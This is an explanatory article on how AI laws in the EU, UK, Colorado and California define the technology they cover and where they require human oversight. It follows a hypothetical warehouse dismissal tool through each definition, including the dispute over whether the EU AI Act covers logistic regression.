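# Human oversight requirements and technology-neutral definitions in AI legislation

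## What must an AI law define, and where can it place a human?

Human oversight requirements are legal duties to have people monitor, correct, approve or stop an automated system. Legislators have put them into general statutes on artificial intelligence (AI), data protection law and, more recently, employment law, mostly for decisions that can deprive someone of a job, a loan or a public benefit. The legislature must define which technology such a duty covers before it can bind anyone. Techniques change faster than statutes, so many legislatures want this definition to be technology-neutral, meaning that it describes what a technology does or causes without naming or favouring a particular technique.

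An AI law's definitions and its rules on human involvement both affect whom it protects. A worker who loses her job because of a software decision may also lose the law's protection, either because the software falls outside the definition or because a manager's signature takes the decision outside the rule.

### How a regulatory statute works

Most AI statutes work in three steps. A definition determines what the law covers, a trigger or risk category determines when duties apply, and the last step sets out the duties, such as telling people about the system or putting a competent person in charge of it. Software that doesn't meet the definition carries no duties under the statute, however much harm it does, and neither does a lot of software that meets it.

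The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, shows all three. Article 3(1) defines an AI system, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break that definition into seven elements. The most important is inference: the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act then sorts systems by risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, sets out the tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and all other systems, which carry no duties under the Act. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to fall into this last group.

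Under the EU's AI Act, a system is high-risk, and subject to the strictest duties short of a ban, if its use is on the Act's list or it is part of a regulated product. Managing workers is a listed use because, according to *Recital 57*, systems that evaluate, promote or dismiss people may have "an appreciable impact on future career prospects" and livelihoods.

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted Articles 22A to 22D into the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. These articles do not define AI, so they treat a one-line formula and a neural network alike. Their safeguards apply when a decision is based at least partly on personal data, has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and is taken with "no meaningful human involvement". The organisation must then tell the person about the decision, let her make representations, and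 give her a way to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The two laws also give human involvement different roles. The AI Act makes human oversight one of the duties, so adding a supervisor is a way of complying. The safeguards in the UK articles apply only when a decision lacks meaningful human involvement, so adding enough of it removes them. Such drafting gives an employer a reason to put somebody's name on each decision, and whether that avoids the safeguards depends largely on how strictly regulators and courts read the word "meaningful".

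### Four kinds of software and one employer

Software that manages workers is common. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025), in *AI at Work*, cite an OECD survey in which over 70% of the managers surveyed said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. But Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), reported evidence of AI systems flagging UK workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

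Suppose a warehouse company uses a tool to help warn and dismiss its pickers, and the tool comes in three versions.

**Version A is a spreadsheet formula.** Someone in the office decides that a picker should handle 90 items an hour. The formula marks pickers for a warning if their four-week average falls below 90, and for dismissal if they get a third warning. People wrote every rule, and the computer only applies them. Because the software's rules are fixed, anybody who can read the formula can predict its result. It can still be unfair, since it doesn't account for a broken scanner or a bad back.

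**Version B is a score learned from past data.** A vendor collects the records of former and current workers (speed, absences, errors, shifts) and labels each one by whether the worker was dismissed or kept. A training procedure then adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs match those labels as closely as it can. The European Commission describes this method, supervised learning, with the example of a spam filter built from emails that people had marked as spam or not spam. The trained model turns a current worker's record into a score, perhaps 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a high score puts her on the dismissal list. Nobody writes the cut-off or chooses the weights. If past managers dismissed night-shift workers more readily, the model will probably give those workers higher scores.

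A general-purpose model also learns from data, but its developers train it for many tasks and expect other companies to build it into their products. Large language models are the most familiar kind, and the European Parliament's examples include OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. A large language model learns to predict the next fragment of text from an enormous body of writing, and the same model can then summarise a contract, write computer code or draft a letter of dismissal. A law that assigns risk by intended use is hard to apply to such a model, because the developer may have had no particular use in mind.

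**Version C is an agent built on a language model.** A language model by itself returns text to whoever typed the question. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no approval of each step. Typically, a developer connects the model to tools, in this case the personnel database and the company's email, and gives it an instruction such as "deal with this month's underperformers". The model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. Version C gathers the records, drafts the notice and sends it, so the worker may be the first person to read it.

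Who is responsible for the tool depends on who made it and who uses it. The AI Act distinguishes the provider from the deployer. According to the definitions reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its authority. If the warehouse company buys Version B, the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. If the company's own staff build the model and the company puts it into service under its own name, it is both. Colorado's legislators used the word "developer" for roughly the provider role.

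### Where a law can put a person

The earliest place for a human is in the design of the system. A provider can build Version B to display the main factors behind each score, or Version C to stop before sending anything. According to the Commission's guidelines, a system's level of autonomy is an important consideration for providers when they devise oversight measures. Nobody reviews individual dismissals at this stage, but the design determines what everyone involved later can see and whether the system has a stop button or something similar.

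A law can also require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, a manager reads the score, looks at the file, and decides whether to send the notice. The Commission's guidelines similarly class an output as a recommendation if people will evaluate it and as a decision if the system applies it automatically. Under California's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies primarily on a system's output to discipline or dismiss someone must have a human corroborate the decision. Approval in advance benefits the worker, who keeps her wages during the review, but it takes more staff time as the number of decisions grows. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends, and a manager with one afternoon to review two hundred flagged names will probably approve most of them.

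Having a person monitor a system while it runs, with the power to stop it, suits software that acts too quickly or too often for someone to approve each decision. A supervisor might halt Version C because dismissals have tripled in a week or all come from one shift. This kind of supervision is good for catching patterns, but it is much less useful to a single worker whose record contains a mistake, and stopping the system does not withdraw a dismissal letter she has already opened.

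Finally, a person can review the decision after a complaint, as in the UK and Colorado models. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives people a chance of "meaningful human review" after an adverse outcome, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, and must consider the relevant evidence. The bill also requires a reviewer who "does not default to the system output", which seems aimed at automation bias. Review on complaint costs the employer least, because only contested decisions need a reviewer. But the worker has to find out that software played a part and then object, quite possibly with no income in the meantime. Legislators therefore tend to pair review with a duty to notify.

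A legislature can require human oversight at several of these places at once. Oversight at one place is a poor substitute for oversight at another, so a statute that requires "human oversight" without specifying where guarantees little.

### What the dismissed worker stands to lose

The EU's AI Act gives no rights to a picker whom the company dismissed using Version A. The Act's definition of an AI system leaves out systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and the European Commission excludes standard spreadsheet software unless it has AI features. If the company had used Version B to reach the same result, the tool would have been classed as high-risk. Even with Version A, if nobody took a real part in the decision, she may have a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies whether or not AI is used.

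The answer is less certain under American law. Colorado's definition excludes spreadsheets that "require human analysis" and use no machine learning, so the company would have to argue that a formula that outputs a decision still requires human analysis. California's definition covers processes derived from "data analytics" but excludes calculators and databases, and a lawyer could argue that Version A is either covered or excluded.

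There is a case for leaving Version A out, because the rule is short, a tribunal can read it, and ordinary employment law already applies to the dismissal. A definition wide enough to cover every spreadsheet would also cover a lot of harmless office work, unless the trigger excluded most of it. But the picker has still lost the same job for much the same reason, and her protection depends on how her employer did the calculation.

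The company could also route every notice through a manager, who opens the queue on Friday and clicks "approve" forty times without opening a file. Where duties apply only to decisions taken "solely" by automated means, the company will argue that a person took these decisions. If that argument succeeds, the duties won't apply to Versions A, B or C. The UK requires *meaningful* human involvement to defeat this argument, but someone then has to establish what the manager did in the few seconds spent on each name. Where the law requires a person's approval, the same forty clicks can pass for compliance.

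Adding a human sign-off is a harder way to avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems include hiring tools that produce scores or rankings "even if a human makes the final decision". If the same reasoning holds for dismissals, Version B remains high-risk despite the Friday signature, though this doesn't settle whether the manager supervised anything.

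### The main laws

Several of these laws are recent, and some of their dates have moved. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the EU's high-risk rules. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026), the UK Parliament replaced a general prohibition that had narrow exceptions with a more permissive scheme built on safeguards. Colorado repealed its broader 2024 AI statute before enforcing it. When the governor signed the replacement in May 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could still delay the start. California's SB 947 leaves the state's separate privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology in force. The table gives the position in December 2026.

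| Law | What it does | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Regulates AI systems by risk and treats worker management as high-risk | Definitions and first bans: 2 February 2025. High-risk rules for employment: 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Prohibits, with exceptions, solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | Allow most such decisions, subject to safeguards that include human intervention | 5 February 2026 |
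| Colorado SB 26-189 | Requires notice, and human review on request, where technology materially influences a consequential decision | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss | 1 July 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Require businesses to give notice, access and some opt-out rights when they use automated technology for significant decisions | 1 January 2027, as adopted in 2025 |

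## How do laws define the technology they cover?

Most statutory definitions of AI and automated decisions fall into a few types. Some compare software with human intelligence, some list programming techniques, and some describe a system's inputs and outputs. Laws about automated decisions usually define them by what people use the output for, and many texts include no definition. Statutes often mix these approaches. The choice of definition matters most for simple software like Version A, the spreadsheet formula that marks slow pickers for dismissal.

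### One hundred definitions

In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the legal scholar Paul Weitzel compared the definitions of AI in one hundred laws, policies, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Weitzel found the texts through news reports, tracking services, law firms' alerts, think tanks and country-by-country searches, then coded each definition by hand, word by word. The sample is neither complete nor random. Fifteen of the texts come from the United States, and a few are bills, although Weitzel was looking for enacted or adopted texts about AI.

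| Element | Texts out of 100 | Share of the 68 texts that define AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 | 79% |
| A "system" | 48 | 71% |
| What it runs on, usually a machine | 48 | 71% |
| Learning or adapting | 46 | 68% |
| Generating output | 42 | 62% |
| Likeness to humans | 36 | 53% |
| Objectives | 33 | 49% |
| Inference or reasoning | 31 | 46% |
| A named technique | 17 | 25% |
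| No definition | 32 | n/a |

In Weitzel's survey, definitions that compare AI with humans tend not to mention outputs. No other pair of elements was negatively correlated. The survey probably undercounts laws on automated decisions because Weitzel searched for texts specifically about AI.

Weitzel also found that a quarter of the jurisdictions use wording that would cover a sundial or a basic calculator. Many definitions accept any "machine-based" or "engineered" system, and a sundial is engineered using astronomical principles. It also derives the hour from the angle of the sun, which counts as inference if inference means only deriving new information from old.

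Most courts would probably look for a way around such a literal reading. The EU AI Act's recitals, for example, say that inference goes beyond "basic data processing". Weitzel replies that Alan Turing proved that a machine with a few simple operations can carry out any computation, so even a large language model is just a large amount of basic data processing. The mathematics is right, but I doubt it settles the legal question, because a tribunal can ask whether a person or a training procedure set the rules, whichever elementary operations the computer performs. The sundial figure is good evidence of loose drafting but weaker evidence of what regulators will enforce.

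### Likeness to human intelligence

The US Congress wrote its first definition of AI into section 238(g) of the annual defence authorisation act for 2019 (the McCain NDAA). The definition has five alternatives, and software needs to meet only one. One covers systems "designed to think or act like a human", and another covers systems for tasks that need "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action". The other three cover systems that work "without significant human oversight" or learn from data, techniques that approximate a "cognitive task", and software agents or robots that act rationally.

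Congress wrote this definition to help run the Department of Defense, not to regulate anyone. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the policy programme Aspen Digital, traces the origins of the main legal definitions, with a different specialist writing each entry. Mark Dalton's entry on section 238(g) explains that the department needed a common vocabulary for budgets, purchasing and the work of a senior AI official. An overly broad definition does little harm there, since the worst result is some ordinary software in the AI budget. In a statute that imposes duties, it would burden everyone who uses that software. Dalton thinks the "cognitive task" wording could arguably cover basic statistical models and rule-based systems, and points out that the section sets no threshold for "significant" human oversight.

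Congress adopted a second definition, based on international wording, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Yet Nathan Walker notes in the same handbook that a 2022 statute and an April 2025 White House budget office memorandum still refer to the older one.

A legal definition that compares technology with human intelligence is hard to apply, even with expert help, because nobody has an agreed definition of human intelligence. As Weitzel argues, such a definition can miss powerful systems that don't resemble people and cover weak ones that do. A tribunal could easily decide that a chatbot imitates a person, but it would find Version B harder to judge because no manager ranks four hundred pickers by adjusting numerical weights. Section 238(g) covers Version B mainly because one of the section's alternative definitions mentions learning from data.

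### Lists of techniques

A legislature can instead name the methods it wants to cover. Canada's Bill C-27, which the government introduced in 2022 and Parliament never passed, covered systems that process data about human activities through "a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning or another technique". (A genetic algorithm improves candidate solutions by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best.) The words "or another technique" remove much of the limit that the list would otherwise set, since they presumably cover even a spreadsheet formula. Brazil's Bill 2338 names machine learning and "logic and knowledge representation", which could cover systems that follow rules written by people.

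A closed list of techniques is probably the easiest definition for a non-specialist to apply. It also excludes simple devices that use none of those techniques. An employer can ask the vendor whether a product uses machine learning, and a truthful answer usually settles whether the definition covers it. Workers have more difficulty finding out because the vendor holds the evidence.

But drafters who name a technique have to guess which methods will matter. Weitzel gives the example of a law on abusive images that names generative adversarial networks, a common way of making images in 2018. Such a law would miss the diffusion models that had largely replaced them by 2024. The technique is also a poor guide to harm, since machine learning can sort both holiday photographs and dismissal lists. Weitzel still prefers "machine learning" to vaguer terms in laws aimed at the most powerful models.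 In a law about dismissals, that term would exclude Version A.

### Inputs, inference and outputs

The most widely copied functional definition of AI comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that published it in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. Neither version has legal force unless a legislature adopts it.

| Part of the definition | 2019 | 2023 |
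|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs named | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus "content" |
| What it affects | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
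| Variation between systems | Autonomy | Autonomy, and adaptiveness after deployment |

Drafters most likely added the word "content" in response to ChatGPT. According to Eleanor Tursman's timeline in Cavello and colleagues, its release in 2022 led them to check that their definitions covered systems that generate text and images.

The change to the objectives is more contentious. Christine Custis, who wrote the handbook's entry on the 2019 text, observes that people may not always define the objectives of AI agents. Weitzel argues that a law limited to "human-defined" objectives would stop applying to a system that had escaped human control, which is the system legislators most want to reach. Weitzel thinks the 2023 wording fails too, on the grounds that an implicit objective is one that an explicit objective implies. That reading seems too narrow, because a court could just as well read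 "implicit" to mean any objective that nobody stated. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology avoided the problem by writing "a given set of objectives", without "human-defined".

The machine-learning researcher Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the handbook's entry on the revision, has a different objection. She thinks the new text removes the developers and makes AI sound as if it exists apart from the people who build it.

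"Infers" causes more trouble in practice. Mitchell argues that rule-based programs do not infer in either the everyday or the technical sense, so the definition misses some well-known AI systems. It also covers traditional weather forecasting based on physics equations, which few people call AI. But Rumman Chowdhury, writing in the same handbook about Colorado's 2024 statute, reads nearly identical words as covering rule-based systems. Weitzel's account of the technical usage helps explain the disagreement. In logic-based AI, inference means applying a programmer's rules to known facts to derive a new one, as Version A does when it compares 84 items an hour with a target of 90. In machine learning, it means running new data through a trained model, as Version B does.

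A tribunal that had only the OECD's definition to apply would need expert evidence, and the experts might well disagree. The European Commission has dealt with this for the EU by issuing guidelines that exclude systems that run only on rules written by people.

"System" is also vague, and Weitzel found no text that defined it. Suppose an app for hiring outdoor workers takes its forecasts from a separate weather app. If the two form one system, rules for high-risk hiring tools might apply to a weather company unaware of the hiring app. Version C, which works through a personnel database and company email, raises the same problem.

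The OECD's wording has still spread. Australia, Chile and Peru used the 2019 version, while the EU and the Council of Europe used the revision. Peru's 2023 law also calls an AI system "electronic-mechanical", which, as Weitzel notes, might exclude software with no moving parts. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines two kinds of definition. It defines artificial intelligence as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning and reasoning, and an AI system in terms close to the OECD's.

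### Role in a decision

Laws on automated decisions focus less on how software works. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US federal bill introduced in 2019, 2022 and 2025, would cover computation that affects decisions about people. The 2022 text covers any computing system or process whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". Critics often complain that definitions like this would cover a spreadsheet. B Cavello, who wrote the entry on the bill in Cavello and colleagues, agrees that they would but defends the broad definition, because a spreadsheet can matter a great deal when someone uses it to make a consequential decision.

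Colorado's SB 26-189 takes a similar approach. It defines "automated decision-making technology" as technology that processes personal data and computes an output "used to make, guide, or assist a decision, judgment, or determination" about an individual. The definition doesn't require the software to learn or infer anything. Colorado's 2024 statute, since repealed, used the OECD's wording, which refers to inference.

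Lawyers disagree about whether Colorado's revised AI law covers more or less than the original. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes the new term as broadening the law's reach, while Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) calls the revised law narrower. Both can be right, because the revised law defines the technology more broadly in some respects but imposes duties only when the technology is used to "materially influence" certain decisions.

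Exclusions determine much of what these laws cover. Colorado excludes fourteen kinds of technology, from firewalls to spell-checking, and separately excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, translate or draft material for human review. A language model that only drafts a dismissal letter might qualify for the second exclusion, but Version C wouldn't, because it also picks who gets the letter.

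California's privacy regulations, which Cavello and colleagues reproduce in draft, exclude the same fourteen technologies, but only "provided that they do not replace human decisionmaking". Colorado attaches a condition only to spreadsheets. An employer that dismissed people based on a calculator's result could therefore lose the exclusion in California but keep it in Colorado. The California text also makes human involvement part of the definition, so the same scoring tool can be regulated at one warehouse but not at another where a manager understands the score, reviews the other evidence and can change the result.

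A worker or tribunal can apply a definition of this kind largely without a computer scientist, because the main evidence is what managers did with the output, which emails and witnesses can show. The dispute is then over how much help counts as "assisting" a decision. These definitions also don't cover harms that involve no decision about anyone, such as a warehouse robot running into a picker.

### No definition

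New Zealand's Algorithm Charter of 2020 "does not specify a technical definition of an algorithm". Its signatories instead commit to focusing on algorithms that have a high risk of unintended consequences or would have a significant impact if something went wrong. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, declined to give a single definition of AI because it "would need to change over time", but listed common features. The UK's rules on automated decisions do not define AI either.

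Under a technology-neutral text, no technical expert has to testify about whether software counts as AI, and even the simplest formula can be covered. The drawback is uncertainty about who must do what. Under the New Zealand charter, the body that uses an algorithm is also the first to judge whether it is risky.

Weitzel's count of 32 texts without a definition overstates how often legislatures choose to leave one out, because it includes the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. These are diplomatic statements, which need a precise boundary much less than a statute with penalties does. The 32 also include some binding laws, and Weitzel suggests that their drafters may have wanted to leave officials room to decide.

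### How wording travels from bill to bill

Legislative drafters usually borrow definitions from earlier texts. Cavello and colleagues sort the definitions they study into four groups, derived from section 238(g), the OECD text, the 2019 Algorithmic Accountability Act and the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Based on interviews with legislative staff, they report that drafters reuse wording for quite different goals, often without recognizing its assumptions.

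The 2019 federal bill defined an automated decision system as a computational process, "including one derived from machine learning, statistics, or other data processing". The word "including" makes these techniques examples, so any computational process qualifies if it makes or facilitates a decision that affects consumers. The 2022 revision kept "including" but replaced the phrase about making or facilitating decisions, partly because its drafters thought the phrase made software sound human.

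A California statute that requires the state's technology department to keep an inventory of high-risk systems in public agencies uses similar wording. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee sets out the statute's definition in its analysis of SB 947. The definition closely resembles the federal bill's but omits the words "including one". A computational process must therefore be "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" to be covered, whereas the federal bill lists such techniques only as examples. The process must also issue "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, that helps or replaces a person's discretionary decision. The statute excludes calculators, databases, firewalls and spam filters, which is sensible for an inventory of government software.

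Legislators next turned to private employers. According to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first attempt, SB 7, in 2025, and a state senator introduced SB 947 the following February. SB 947 repeats the inventory definition almost word for word, including its exclusions. Its separate definition of artificial intelligence follows the OECD's 2023 text, so the dispute over "infer" can arise here too.

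CDF Labor Law (2026) describes the result as very broad and not limited to tools marketed as AI, which is true of Version B. But for a picker selected by Version A, the missing words "including one" could decide the case. Under the federal bill's wording, the formula would only need to be a computational process, so whether it counts as data analytics would not matter.

### The dismissal tool under each definition

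The table applies each wording to the three versions of the tool, leaving aside whom the text binds and whether it ever became law.

| Definition | Version A: formula | Version B: learned score | Version C: agent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human likeness: section 238(g) | Probably not, unless comparing speeds is a "cognitive task" | Yes, it learns from data | Yes | Experts, on what is human-like |
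| Techniques: Canada's Bill C-27 | Arguable, as "another technique" | Yes | Yes | The vendor's technical description |
| Function: OECD, 2023 | Disputed, depending on "infers" | Yes | Yes | Experts, on what inference means |
| Decision role: Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | How managers used the output |
| Decision role: California SB 947 | Arguable, as "data analytics" | Yes | Probably, if choosing a worker is a "classification" | How managers used the output and, for Version A, how the tool works |
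| Decision role: Colorado SB 26-189 | Only if the spreadsheet doesn't "require human analysis" | Yes | Yes | How managers used the output |
| No definition: New Zealand's charter | Yes, if the impact is serious | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | The likely harm |

Weitzel concludes that a universal definition of AI is probably impossible, despite promising a new definition in the article's introduction. Weitzel suggests that legislators either regulate something else, such as AI companies, computing infrastructure or the harm itself, or accept that a definition will misclassify some borderline systems and choose whether it covers too much or too little. Weitzel favours an over-inclusive definition for autonomous weapons, where missing a system could be catastrophic, and an under-inclusive one for telemarketing, where the harm is some unwanted calls.

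Dismissal is far less dangerous than a weapon, but the same comparison favours a broad definition. If the law includes Version A by mistake, the employer has to issue a notice and use some of a manager's time, but if the law leaves it out, a worker can lose her chance to have a mistaken record corrected. The case for a broad definition weakens as the duties get heavier, since an expensive audit of every office formula would be hard to justify. Weitzel also suggests that employment rules could replace "autonomy" with "autonomy over termination", so that a tribunal would not have to decide how independent the software is in general.

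## What counts as an AI system under the EU AI Act?

The EU's legislators first considered a definition that covered too much software, then a narrower one, and then settled on wording close to the OECD's. Article 3(1) of the AI Act contains the final definition, which has seven elements, but only the requirement that a system "infers" excludes much ordinary software. The European Commission has since explained how it interprets that word, but specialists still disagree about whether it covers logistic regression, one of the most common statistical methods in business.

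### From a list of techniques to the OECD's wording

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 relied on an annex of techniques that included machine learning, general statistical procedures and optimisation methods. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) reports that the main objection was that the annex would have covered many conventional programs. Other critics worried that the list would miss future techniques, or that nobody could update it fast enough.

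National governments shared the first concern, according to IAPP's *Europe's rulebook for artificial intelligence takes shape*. In December 2022 the Council, which represents them, narrowed the definition to systems developed through machine learning or "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). It also replaced the annex with two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The recitals listed logistic regression as a machine learning technique.

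The European Parliament wanted a technology-neutral definition that could apply to "the AI systems of today and tomorrow". On 14 June 2023 it voted 499 to 28 to adopt a text aligned with the OECD's definition, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers. IAPP quoted Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who welcomed the change because it acknowledged that some AI systems have no specific objectives.

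The final text follows the OECD's November 2023 revision almost word for word, so Article 3(1) names no technique. The Council's two approaches remain in Recital 12, which guides interpretation but is not part of the definition. Logistic regression is no longer mentioned by name.

### The seven elements

| Element | Wording in Article 3(1) | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | "machine-based system" | Work that people do without a computer |
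| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing |
| Objectives | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Almost nothing |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Software that only applies rules people wrote, and some simple statistics |
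| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Almost nothing, since these are only examples |
| Influence | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Very little, since potential influence is enough |

The European Commission reads "machine-based" broadly enough to include quantum computers and even biological systems that provide computing capacity.

Recital 12 describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". For the Commission, a system that needs someone to type in every input still qualifies if it generates the output by itself. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, objects that most programs, including Microsoft Word, run automatically once somebody has written them. Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, also finds it difficult to identify software that would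 fail this test.

A narrower reading of autonomy is possible, because the Commission adds that a human must not have "explicitly and exactly specified" the output. That might exclude software that only follows written rules. But Poretschkin points out that autonomy would then mean much the same as inference. If autonomy means only automation, it can't distinguish AI from other software.

Under the definition, a system "may" be adaptive, meaning that it keeps learning while in use, but it doesn't have to be. A vendor therefore can't take Version B, the learned dismissal score, outside the Act by freezing its weights before the sale.

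The objectives element excludes few systems because an objective can be explicit or implicit. A developer might encode an explicit objective as a cost function to minimise, while people can deduce an implicit one from a system's behaviour or training data. The Commission distinguishes both from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. For example, Version B's objective is to match the labels on past records that show who was dismissed or kept, and its intended purpose is to help choose whom to dismiss. The high-risk rules depend on the intended purpose, even if the objective sounds harmless.

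Villalobos-Quesada notes that neither the Act nor the Commission sets a minimum level of influence. A score that puts a worker on a dismissal list would presumably qualify under any standard.

### How the Commission reads "infers"

The European Commission (2025) approved its draft guidelines on the definition of an AI system on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply. In late April, Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) noted that the Commission had not yet formally adopted them. It did so on 29 July 2025, without changing the passages on excluded software. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In its announcement, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), the Commission said it would update the guidelines as necessary.

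The European Commission distinguishes a system's building phase from its use phase, and does not require every element of the definition to be present in both. Machine-learning engineers use "inference" for the use phase, but the Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" more broadly, as referring to the building phase, in which a system derives a model from data or encoded knowledge. On this reading, Version B infers because a training procedure set its weights, even though it performs fixed arithmetic in use.

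Recital 12 names two kinds of technique that enable inference. One is machine learning, and the other is the logic- and knowledge-based approach, in which human experts encode facts and rules and the software makes inferences from them. The Commission's example of this approach is an early expert system for medical diagnosis, which draws conclusions from a patient's symptoms.

The expert system example is hard to reconcile with the same recital's exclusion of systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons", since doctors supplied the expert system's rules too. Presumably the difference is that a reasoning engine combines the rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down in advance. But the Commission later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ. Linklaters complains that "logic-based" is unclear because all computer programs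 use logic.

The Act clearly covers some systems that never learned from data. Article 10, which the European Union amended in July 2026, has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models". A vendor therefore can't escape the definition just by showing that its product involves no training.

### Simpler software that the Commission leaves out

The European Commission excludes four groups of software from the definition of an AI system. The first is basic data processing, which follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The Commission's examples include a database search for last month's customers, a spreadsheet without AI features, and a sales dashboard that shows trends but does not recommend which products to promote.

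Classical heuristics also don't count as AI systems. These are practical methods for finding an approximate answer, as in a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions without learning from past games. Simple predictions, such as always forecasting that a share will trade at its historical average price, don't count either.

The fourth group, systems for improving mathematical optimisation, is odder because some of them use machine learning. The Commission excludes weather models that use it to speed up a physics simulation, and satellite systems that use it to predict network traffic and allocate bandwidth. It reasons that the learning improves computing performance and does not adjust the systems' decision-making "in an intelligent way".

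The Commission also says that nobody should apply the definition mechanically. AI systems vary too much for an exhaustive list, and Recital 12 calls for a definition flexible enough to accommodate new technology, so an assessor must examine each system's architecture and functions. This is sensible, but it leaves companies with little certainty. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* says that the guidelines lack a practical approach and "grip".

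The reasons given for the exclusions don't form a consistent test. Linklaters observes that many AI tools also solve optimisation problems, and that the weather exclusion seems to depend on the software's purpose rather than how it works. The Commission also treats many years of established use as a sign of basic data processing, so a technique could stop counting as AI as it gets older. It excludes simple predictors "due to [their] performance", without saying how well a system must perform to count as AI. Read literally, this could exempt a model used to decide dismissals because it performs no better than a crude average, though the examples suggest that the Commission had only baseline forecasts in mind.

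Weitzel points out that even a large language model reduces to very simple operations, which helps explain why AI systems are hard to separate from "basic data processing". No individual operation marks the boundary, so the Commission has to look at how people built the software, what they use it for and how long they have used it, and these criteria can conflict.

### The dispute over logistic regression

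Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Suppose the vendor builds Version B this way, using three measures:

z = −2 + 0.2 × (items per hour below target) + 0.35 × (absences) + 0.33 × (errors)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vendor chooses the measures and the form of the equation. Training then finds the four numbers that make the past dismissals in the data most probable. A picker who is six items an hour short, with four absences and three errors, has a z of 1.59 and a score of about 0.83, which anyone could check with a calculator.

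Paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes systems that speed up or approximate long-established ways of optimising, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission explains that these models "have the capacity to infer" but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". This contradicts Recital 12 of the Act, under which the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing.

Poretschkin proposes grading systems by how much the data shape them. The table applies the levels to the dismissal tool.

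| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Version A's formula |
| 1 | The numbers in an equation whose form people chose | The regression above |
| 2 | Which of several predefined options to use | A regression whose software also picks the measures |
| 3 | The structure of the rules | A decision tree that finds its own cut-offs |
| 4 | How to represent the data in the first place | A neural network |

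If paragraph 42 excludes regression, Level 1 may fall outside the Act, Levels 3 and 4 fall inside it, and Level 2 is borderline. If fitting an equation to data counts as deriving a model, the definition covers every level from Level 1 up. The framework does not establish which reading is correct. It also leaves out logic- and knowledge-based systems, which do not learn from data.

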